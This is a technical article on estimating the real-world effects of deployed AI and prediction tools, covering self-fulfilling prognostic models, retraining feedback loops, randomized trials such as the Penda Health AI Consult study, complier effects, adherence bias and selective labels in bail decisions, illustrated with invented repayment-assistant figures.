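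A falling AUC can likewise mean that a model is helping patients. Suppose a hospital starts using a model that flags ward patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure. Of 100 high-risk patients, 50 would have developed it without the model, but early treatment cuts that to 20. Another 100 patients are low-risk, and 10 of them develop it with or without the model. The number of cases halves, but the AUC drops from 0.74 to 0.60, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

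A check of calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, would by contrast reveal that something had changed. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived once it was in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. Either the hospital treats people as it did before, or it has changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Unchanged calibration, which a developer might report as a success, may therefore mean that the tool is useless.

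These results come from proofs and simulations, and the paper does not document a deployed model that harmed patients in this way. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and other things change over time. As in the example, however, doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a new model in a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

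### Retraining on outcomes the model has altered

When predictions stop matching outcomes, developers usually retrain the model on recent data. In the radiotherapy case, the retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and withholding treatment from those patients would look even more sensible.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with ECMO. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so from 2020 to 2025 such patients don't receive it, and they die. The retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't find out because none of them receive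 it, which leaves no overlap between treated and untreated patients.

Even a correct prediction can block learning in this way. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction did not harm that patient, but the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have worked.

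Retraining can also make a helpful output look unnecessary. Before the repayment assistant launched, 70% of organized customers succeeded, and with it 74% do. Suppose the company decides to stop showing the plan to anyone with a predicted success rate above 72%. Under the old model, organized customers would still see the plan, because their predicted rate is 70%. A model retrained on the new log would predict 74%, so they would lose the plan even though 4 of those points came from showing it. Their success rate would fall back to 70%, and after the next retraining they would see the plan again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem over repeated updates.

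One model's predictions can also distort the data used for another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, who recommend that health systems record which patients' care was influenced by a prediction. Analysts need that record to separate the effects of earlier predictions from other influences on outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that a prediction influenced. That would weaken the feedback loop between predictions and outcomes, but the remaining cases would include patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, perhaps because those patients looked stronger than their records suggested. Randomly withholding predictions in a small share of cases, where ethical, avoids this problem.

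### Writing down the estimand

Before opening the log, an analyst should name the decision the estimate will inform and use it to choose among the four questions. The analyst then needs to specify five details of the estimand, which the repayment example can illustrate.

1. **Unit.** Decide what to count. If the unit is a conversation, a customer who returns to the assistant ten times counts ten times, so the customer is the better choice here.
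2. **Options compared.** State both options, including what happens to people who don't get the advice. "Shown the plan or shown the ordinary payment page" is a different comparison from "follows the plan or doesn't". For an action that goes on for months, also say how long a person has to keep it up.
3. **Outcome.** Define success so that two people reading the same record would agree on it. "The account is up to date" is clearer than "the customer is doing better".
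4. **Time.** Give a starting point and an end point, and start the clock when the decision is made. If an analyst counts everyone who eventually signs up as a follower from day one, followers will look better than they should: someone who joins in month four must still have had an open account in month four, while customers whose accounts closed earlier never had the chance to join.
5. **Population.** Include the people for whom the decision is open and who could receive either option. A customer who has already paid in full doesn't belong in the comparison.

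For the launch decision, the estimand might cover customers who are behind on their bills when they first open the assistant. It would be the difference between the share whose accounts would be up to date six months later if the assistant showed all of them the plan and the share if it showed all of them the ordinary payment page. In the invented figures, this difference is 2.5 points, assuming that customers who see only the payment page do as well as those who don't follow the plan. The company would need new data to estimate the difference, because its log has no comparison group for showing the plan.

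## Randomizing AI outputs in live use

The company can create the missing comparison group by showing the plan to a random half of its customers and the ordinary payment page to the other half. If it does this with 10,000 new customers, each group will contain about 2,500 organized and 2,500 strained people, although the company may not know which are which. Among customers who see the plan, 74% of the organized and 31% of the strained succeed, for a total of 2,625 people, or 52.5%. Among those who see the ordinary page, the rates are 70% and 30%, for a total of 2,500 people, or 50%. Showing the plan therefore raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

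Write Z = 1 for customers who see the plan and Z = 0 for those who don't. Because chance alone sets Z, it is unrelated to anything about the customer, including both potential outcomes, so

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[Y(shown)] − E[Y(not shown)]

Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. It is the effect of assigning people to receive the AI output, whether or not they follow it.

Randomization determines only who sees the plan, and customers still choose whether to follow it. In the treatment arm, 2,000 organized and 500 strained customers do follow it. Their success rate is 67%, against 38% for those who ignore it, so the 29-point gap from the original log reappears even in a perfectly randomized trial. Comparing the followers with the whole control arm gives an estimate of 17 points, which is also wrong. The same problem affects any comparison that groups customers by something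 that happens after assignment, such as how long they chat with the assistant.

Randomization also balances the arms only on average. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed. But the tasks in that arm happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made before the assignment. Adjusting for those forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

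### What to randomize

A company can randomize **access** to a tool. The estimated effect then includes the effects of everything that comes with access, such as training, reminders and extra time spent reading alerts, so it is useful for deciding whether to buy or launch the tool.

A study can randomize whether advice is displayed by running the system on every case but showing the result only for some. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a defendant's risk score only if the case number was even. This design also records the advice that decision makers would have seen in the control cases.

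Randomizing the **model version** measures how much one model helps compared with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight. The effect of using AI compared with using none could be smaller or larger than this difference, depending on how much Opus 4.6 helps.

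Finally, the system can randomize the **individual response**, for example by choosing between a short and a long answer with known probabilities. This isolates the effect of the wording, but in a conversation each answer changes what the user types next, so the effect of one answer includes its influence on the rest of the exchange.

### Choosing the unit

The trial also needs a unit of assignment. A small unit gives more data, but a larger one is often necessary to keep one unit's treatment from affecting another's outcome.

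| Unit | Suitable for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Length or tone of one answer | Earlier answers affect later ones |
| User | Advice that someone acts on over weeks | Users talk to each other |
| Professional | Tools that people learn from | Fewer units, with similar outcomes within each |
| Site | Tools that change how a team works | Very few units, which may differ a lot |
| Time block | People competing for the same staff or stock | Effects carry over into the next block |

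The repayment company can randomize customers. To find out how many it needs, it has to choose a power, the probability that the trial will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number per arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₁ = 0.525 and p₀ = 0.50, this gives about 6,300 people per arm. The trial of 10,000 customers would be somewhat too small, with a power of about 70%. The required number is large partly because only half the customers follow the plan. If all did, the effect would be 5 percentage points and about 1,600 people per arm would be enough.

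Clustering increases the requirement. Suppose that human advisers present the plan, each to 50 customers, and that the company randomizes the advisers. Some advisers are better than others, so two customers of the same adviser will tend to have more similar outcomes than two customers of different advisers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. With m customers per adviser, the company has to multiply its sample by the design effect:

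1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Even an ICC as small as 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.98 when each adviser has 50 customers. This raises the required sample to about 12,400 customers per arm, or roughly 250 advisers. Giving the same advisers more customers helps less and less, because at this ICC even an adviser with thousands of customers provides no more information than 50 independent customers would.

### What to log and when to stop

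For each unit, the log should contain the assignment, its probability, the time, and the exact version of the system. It should also contain anything measured beforehand that helps predict the outcome, such as the developers' forecasts. The company needs to follow up everyone it assigned, including people who never open the assistant again.

The data need separate columns for what the system produced and what the person saw. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the death of an infant after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because Penda was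 not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them and red alerts did not appear reliably.

The company should also decide in advance when to stop the trial. If it checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Some methods allow early checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. If the outcome is measured at six months, the trial must also continue for six months after the last customer joins.

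### The Penda Health trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether AI Consult improves patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial took place between April and July 2025 at 16 Penda facilities, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The team randomized 103 of these clinicians, 52 to use the medical records system with AI Consult and 51 without it. They didn't randomize patients, because a clinician who switched between the two conditions could apply what they had learned from the tool to patients in the control arm.

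The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which arm a patient was in.

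Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment for clinician and facility, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), with values below 1 favouring the AI. The model estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for 80% power to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, assuming a design effect of 1.5.

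The effect on clinicians' notes was clearer. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high in the AI arm for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. These ratings are weaker evidence about care than they appear, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record that the experts read. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not differ detectably between the arms.

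Clinicians often did not do what the tool advised. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel rated about 92% of the alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow them unjustified. The trial's main estimate averages over this behaviour. It measures the effect of giving Penda's clinicians the tool, and better adherence might have produced a different result.

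An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial for harm. The trial had no rule for stopping early for benefit and ran to its planned size. The team considered extending it to measure hospitalizations and deaths, but decided not to because simulations suggested that this would take more than 100,000 patients.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

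The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI (an odds ratio of 1.08), while the adjusted estimate favoured it. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | **98 of 4,000 (2.45%)** | **70 of 4,000 (1.75%)** |

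The AI reduces failures in both clinics, but it looks harmful overall because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure is common.

Penda's arms were similarly unbalanced. The Zimmerman facility provided 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 8.6% in the control arm, while Pipeline provided 1.9% and 13%. With only 103 clinicians across 16 facilities, chance can easily produce imbalances of this size, even in a trial with thousands of patients. A few busy clinicians with unusual failure rates could also have shifted the raw figures, which count every patient equally.

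The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 facilities. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each facility's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients within facilities. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

### The earlier study of 39,849 visits

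Korom and colleagues had reported more encouraging results from a rollout of the same tool between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have access, although readers might infer from the paper's label, "quality improvement study," that Penda chose who got the tool. Some clinicians left before the rollout began, so 57 had AI Consult and 49 did not.

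The main outcome was errors, which a panel of 108 physicians judged from the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which visits involved AI. During the main period, clinicians with access to the AI made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. About a week later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, which was not a significant difference. Some 60% of patients had no outcome data.

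So the two studies don't really conflict. Both found better-rated notes but no clear change in patient outcomes, and fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily improve patients' health.

The two studies also tested somewhat different interventions. In the first month of the rollout, when clinicians had training but little encouragement, treatment errors fell by only 4% (95% interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction). Penda then appointed peer champions, coached people individually and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The 13% reduction is therefore the effect of the tool together with this campaign, whereas the later trial added no incentives to use the tool. That trial began four days after the rollout ended, in almost the same clinics. Some clinicians in its control arm had probably used AI Consult already, and anything they had learned from it would make the arms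 more alike.

Throughout the rollout, the tool also ran for clinicians without access, who couldn't see its alerts. Penda called this shadow mode. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group finished with a red alert unresolved, compared with 40% in the other group. This comparison includes all visits, so the random assignment supports it.

The assignment gives less support to another result, a 31.5% reduction in diagnostic errors among visits with at least one red alert. As clinicians in the AI group learned to avoid common mistakes, the share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the control group stayed at 45% to 50%. The AI group's red-alert visits may therefore have involved different kinds of cases from the control group's.

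### Spillover between arms

Random assignment doesn't stop one person's treatment from affecting another person's outcome. Korom and colleagues quote a clinician who thought that better notes from AI users had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Agweyu and colleagues could not prevent clinicians in the same building from discussing cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some of their control clinicians access to the AI tool.

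This kind of spillover makes an effective tool look less effective than it is. If one in ten of the repayment company's control customers heard about the plan from a friend and responded as if the assistant had shown it to them, the control arm's success rate would rise to 50.25%. The measured effect would fall to 2.25 points, and the company would need about 7,700 people per arm to detect it.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If customers on the plan overloaded the helpline, success in the control arm would fall, and the gap between the arms would exceed the gain from showing everyone the plan.

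### Professionals who respond to how often they see advice

The same professional may treat advice differently depending on how often it appears. Raji and Liu model a judge who follows a recommendation with probability b + a × (share of past cases with a recommendation). A judge who rarely sees a score may ignore it to stay consistent, while one who sees it in every case builds it into a routine.

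Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.6, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 10 points. If a trial randomizes case by case and shows the judge the score in half of the cases, the judge follows it 50% of the time and the trial finds a 5-point effect. If the court then adopts the score for every case, the judge will follow it 80% of the time and the effect will be 8 points. Although the trial was properly randomized, it estimated the effect of showing the score in only half of the cases, which no court plans to do.

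The error can also go the other way, because judges may have a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings and pay less attention to each one as the number grows. Suppose they follow a recommendation with probability 0.5 − 0.4 × (share of past cases with a visible high-risk warning), and half of all scores are high-risk. If a trial shows judges half of the scores, the measured effect will be 4 points, but showing all of them will produce an effect of only 3 points. In another version of the model, judges lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes.

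Raji and Liu tested these ideas on the Dane County data by simulating several judges in place of the real one. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The simulation assumes that judges behave as the model describes, so it shows how large the problem could be but doesn't establish that the Dane County judge behaved this way. The original researchers had found no significant influence of one case on another. Raji and Liu respond that the original test reshuffled the order of the cases without changing the share that had a score, so it could not detect a reaction to that share.

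As a remedy, they propose randomizing decision-makers as well as cases, so that some always see advice, some never do, and perhaps some see it half the time. This takes many decision-makers, because in a trial with one judge in each arm, any difference between the two judges would look like an effect of the score. The Penda trial avoided partial exposure by giving each clinician the tool for every patient or for none.

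### Dropping out and refusing to take part

People who leave after assignment can bias the comparison. If one in ten of the repayment company's control customers who failed also closed their accounts and disappeared from the data, the control arm would show 2,500 successes among 4,750 people, or 52.6%, which would hide the 2.5-point effect. In the Penda trial, researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. Those are small shares of the total, but the arms differed by only eight failures.

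When people refuse before the assignment, the comparison between those who take part remains fair, but it may not apply to anyone else. Seeing the plan helps organized customers more than strained ones (4 points versus 1). If half of the organized customers declined to join to avoid the risk of missing out on the plan, the trial would correctly estimate an effect of 2 points for its participants. But if the company applied that estimate to all its customers, it would underestimate the effect, which is 2.5 points.

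Both problems have arisen in experiments with software developers. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down by 19%. The developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. It paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original, and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

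The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit. According to METR (2026), the research organization that ran both experiments, 30% to 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks in the no-AI arm.

In the follow-up, METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the original study (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the experiment is missing the developers and tasks for which people expected AI to help most. Expectations were a poor guide to AI's effect in the original study, but they may have become more informative. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data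 in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take much less time with AI.

METR has considered randomizing developers instead of tasks, so each would use AI for everything or nothing. Developers then couldn't withhold particular tasks to keep them out of the no-AI arm, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. Assigning everyone the same task also prevents developers from choosing which tasks to submit. METR's November 2026 pilot did this and gave each group a different AI model, so no one had to work without AI. However, because it compared only two models, the pilot can't measure how much either helps relative to working without AI.

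## Separating the recommendation from the human who follows or overrides it

A randomized trial of an AI tool measures the effect of offering it, averaged over people who follow its advice and people who don't. Often someone also wants to know whether following the advice helps, and whether people are right when they override it. The easiest comparison, between cases where someone followed the advice and cases where nobody did, can overstate the effect of following it. In the repayment example, the gap is 29 points when the true effect is 5, and it is just as large inside a perfectly randomized trial.

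### Prompt responses to a sepsis alert

Published studies of deployed AI have relied on this comparison too. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, scans hospital records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asks clinicians to evaluate the patients it flags. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) covers five hospitals, where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. It focuses on 6,877 patients with sepsis who were flagged before anyone had started antibiotics. Among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, 14.6% died in hospital, compared with 19.2% of the rest. Adjusting for patients' presentation and severity of illness reduced this gap from 4.6 percentage points to 3.3.

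Several things could lead to both prompt confirmation and survival. A well-staffed ward answers alerts sooner and looks after its patients better. Sepsis with textbook symptoms is easier to confirm and perhaps easier to treat. A clinician may see little point in confirming an alert for a dying patient who has chosen comfort care. The bias could be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look worst.

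Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that the researchers call the result an association, and gives the example of a small or overwhelmed care team. Roy Adams, the lead author, told the outlet that a broad team of experts had tried to control for as many factors as possible. Such controls are a reasonable defence against differences in recorded severity, but a weaker one against differences that hospital records capture poorly, such as how busy a nurse was that evening.

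Even perfect adjustment could not show what would have happened without TREWS, because all 6,877 patients had an alert and the comparison was between faster and slower clinician responses. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality where emergency departments had an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). The adjusted relative reduction in the TREWS study was also about 19%, but the two figures don't confirm each other, because the pooled figure compares having an alert system with not having one and the TREWS figure compares fast responses with slow ones.

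There is less randomized evidence from later studies, and most of it concerns the speed of treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured what happened in real care, and only one of those three was randomized. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that in this trial, at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of 256 sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of 318 in the control group. The median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

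The same review describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients, in which the alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital, out of 28, rose from 22.5 to 24.1. This is better evidence of a benefit to patients than the TREWS comparison, but it doesn't separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist. Both trials also analysed only patients with sepsis, so their results could be misleading if the alert changed which patients doctors diagnosed with it.

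### The placebo that seemed to prolong life

The classic warning about adherence comes from the placebo group of the Coronary Drug Project, which gave 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack either a placebo or one of five treatments. In 1980 its researchers reported that men who took their placebo regularly were more likely to survive than men who did not, and that adjusting for many other predictors of death did not remove the difference. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) put the gap at 10.9 percentage points over five years (95% interval 7.5 to 14.4).

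A placebo is very unlikely to prevent death, so nearly all of that gap must reflect differences between the men. Men who take their pills may also exercise, keep appointments and take their other medicines, and men whose health is failing may stop taking pills. The gap appeared even though the trial admitted only men who had taken at least 80% of their placebo during a two-month test period. It corresponds to the 24 points that would separate followers from non-followers in the repayment example even without a plan.

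Many researchers concluded that nobody could adjust for adherence and that only the intention-to-treat effect could be trusted. Murray and Hernán disagree. When they reanalysed the 2,787 men in the placebo arm in 2016, the gap fell to 2.5 points (−2.1 to 7.0). They handled missed visits differently, improved the adjustment for health at enrolment, and also adjusted for each man's condition during the trial, including symptoms, blood pressure and other medicines. This last step matters because a man's health in March can affect whether he takes his pills in April.

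In their 2018 paper, they followed the men from visit to visit and stopped counting a man once his adherence changed. The estimated gap was 0.01 points, but the interval ran from 12.2 points in one direction to 13.2 in the other. Alternative models gave estimates between −0.7 and 4.5, also with wide intervals. These results suggest that good data can remove most of the bias, but they don't establish that all of it was removed.

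The Coronary Drug Project recorded 39 variables about each man at the start and checked most of them again every four months. Deployment logs rarely contain data this good. The project's analysts also knew roughly what the right answer was, because the pills were inert. Analysts who compare people who follow an AI's advice with people who ignore it have no known answer to check their adjusted results against.

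### The effect on people who follow advice because they saw it

Randomization lets us estimate the effect of following advice without measuring how followers differ from others. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, first warn against two shortcuts. A per-protocol analysis drops everyone who departed from the assigned option. In the repayment trial, this compares followers with the whole control arm and gives the misleading estimate of 17 points. An as-treated analysis compares followers with everyone else in either arm, 46% of whom succeed, and gives an estimate of 21 points.

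A better method starts from how each customer would respond to either assignment. Half the customers are *compliers*, who follow the plan if the assistant shows it to them and otherwise do not. The other half are *never-takers*, who don't follow it in either case. Randomization gives both arms about the same mix of the two. If seeing the plan makes no difference to never-takers, the whole difference between the arms comes from compliers:

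intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × effect on compliers

2.5 points = 0.5 × effect on compliers

The effect on compliers, which statisticians call the complier average effect, is therefore 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 points. This matches the true effect of following the plan, even though the analyst never learned who was organized and who was strained.

The same reasoning gives the rate at which followers would have succeeded without the plan, which could not be calculated from the original log. In the arm that saw the plan, 1,675 of the 2,500 people who followed it succeeded, as did 950 of the 2,500 who ignored it. The control arm has the same mix of compliers and never-takers, so about 950 of its 2,500 successes should belong to never-takers. That leaves about 1,550 successes among its 2,500 compliers, or 62%.

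The calculation assumes that assignment is random and changes how many people follow the plan. It also assumes that one person's assignment does not affect anyone else's outcome, and that nobody would follow the plan only when the assistant does not show it. Finally, it assumes that showing the plan affects success only by getting people to follow it, a condition called the exclusion restriction.

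Some control customers may find the plan on their own, and the method can handle this if the company records it. In the earlier spillover example, one in ten control customers hears about the plan from a friend, 5% of the control arm follows it, and the difference in outcomes between the arms is 2.25 points. The company should divide this by the difference in the share of customers following the plan, now 45 percentage points, which again gives 2.25 / 0.45 = 5. If it overlooked the control customers who followed the plan and divided by 0.5, it would get 4.5.

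Dividing adds no information to the trial. With 5,000 people per arm, the 95% interval for the 2.5-point effect runs from about 0.5 to 4.5, so the interval for the complier effect runs from about 1 to 9. The estimate also applies only to compliers, 80% of whom are organized. In this example everyone would gain 5 points from following the plan, but in real data people who ignore advice may have good reasons for doing so, and persuading them to follow it could help less or do harm.

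Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin A in 450 Indonesian villages where the gap between the two effects was large. The distribution system failed to reach 20% of the children who should have received the vitamin. Mortality was about 40% lower in the villages assigned to receive it, but more than 70% lower among children the system would reach. Dividing 40% by 0.8 gives only 50%, but that rule applies to differences in risk, not percentage reductions. The published figures imply that the children the system missed were roughly three times as likely to die as the others would have been without vitamin A. Comparing children who got the vitamin with those who missed it would therefore have greatly exaggerated its benefit.

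### When advice changes people who reject it

The exclusion restriction is plausible for a capsule that never reaches the patient, but it is harder to defend for advice, because a person who reads a recommendation and rejects it can still decide differently than they would have without it.

Suppose seeing the repayment plan prompts some never-takers to set up their own payment reminders, which raises success among never-takers by 1 point. The difference between the arms becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 points, and dividing by 0.5 gives 6 instead of 5. The error grows quickly as adherence falls. With 10% adherence, the difference would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points, and dividing by 0.1 would give 14.

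Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, observed this kind of influence in an experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians read descriptions of difficult cases and chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans, which combined fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every plan in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal plan only 31.8% of the time.

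Many of the physicians moved part of the way towards the advice, for example by giving the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a plan one step away from it, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, 21.3% did, compared with 48.7% without AI. The increase with poor recommendations could be due to chance on its own, but the difference between the two changes was clear. Some physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

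The complier formula gives an implausible estimate here. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of physicians who chose exactly the recommended plan by 18.8 points, from 8.0% to 26.8%, while the share of optimal decisions rose by 9.2 points. Dividing 9.2 by 0.188 suggests that following the recommendation made a decision 49 points more likely to be optimal. But the recommendation was optimal less than a third of the time, and physicians did not accept it significantly more often when it was good. If the 9.2-point improvement is real (it was not statistically significant), much of it probably came from physicians who would be logged as having overridden the AI.

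The paper therefore argues against recording advice simply as followed or not followed. Those two labels would also have misdescribed the Penda trial, where clinicians partly followed more than half of the red alerts.

Advice can also affect people who never see it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one version, players could hand a turn to an AI agent. Access to the agent raised a player's gains by an estimated 0.028, on a scale where 1 is the most the group could achieve. 64.6% of players used the agent for at least one offer, and dividing the estimated gain by that share gives 0.043.

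Neither estimate was statistically significant, and the no-AI groups came from an earlier study. Even with more data, 0.043 would not isolate the gain from a player's own use of the agent, because everyone in a group had access to it and a player who never used it could still receive better offers from players who did. Zhu and colleagues say the adjusted figure combines the effect of a player's own delegation with these spillovers. The group-level comparison avoids this problem because it estimates only the effect of giving all three players access.

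### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Overrides are hard to judge when the decision under review determines which outcomes can be observed, which is known as the selective labels problem. A court, for example, never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The repayment company doesn't have this problem because it eventually learns what happened to every account, whether or not the customer followed the plan.

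An analyst who assumes that detained defendants would, if released, have behaved like released defendants with the same file ignores anything the judge saw that the file does not contain, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain this problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts.

In an invented example, 100 defendants have identical risk scores. A judge releases the 60 who seem settled, and 6 of them (10%) miss their court date or commit another offence. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 16 would have done so. An analyst concludes from the 10% that an algorithm could safely release all 100 with about 10 cases of misconduct, but the true number is 22. If the judge had instead reacted to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's clothes, the two groups would be alike and a 10% rate among those released would apply to all 100. The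 analyst cannot tell from the log which of these happened.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi pair this with the "omitted payoff" problem. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have had another aim, such as deterrence. Analysts who count only misconduct will record a decision made for another aim as a prediction error.

### Comparing a judge, a judge with a score, and the score alone

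A trial can avoid part of the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how, using the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge saw a risk score. The score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

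In this framework, whether a decision is an error depends on how the person would behave if released on a signature bond. A decision is a false negative if the judge grants the bond and the person then misbehaves, and a false positive if the judge requires cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The court can count false negatives but not false positives, because it never observes how someone required to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond.

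The *change* in false positives is still measurable. Because the trial assigns scores at random, both arms should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge grants the bond to more of these people in one arm, fewer of them can be left among those who must pay cash. Here are invented figures for 1,000 cases in each arm:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score | Change |
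|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Signature bond, behaved | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved | unknown | unknown | −30 |

The score prevents 40 errors per 1,000 cases, even though nobody can say how many unnecessary bail decisions there were in either arm. Some people think that a false positive is worse than a false negative, or the reverse. With ℓ as the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, the change in total cost is

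change in cost = (change in "bond, misbehaved") − ℓ × (change in "bond, behaved")

which comes to −10 − 30ℓ here.

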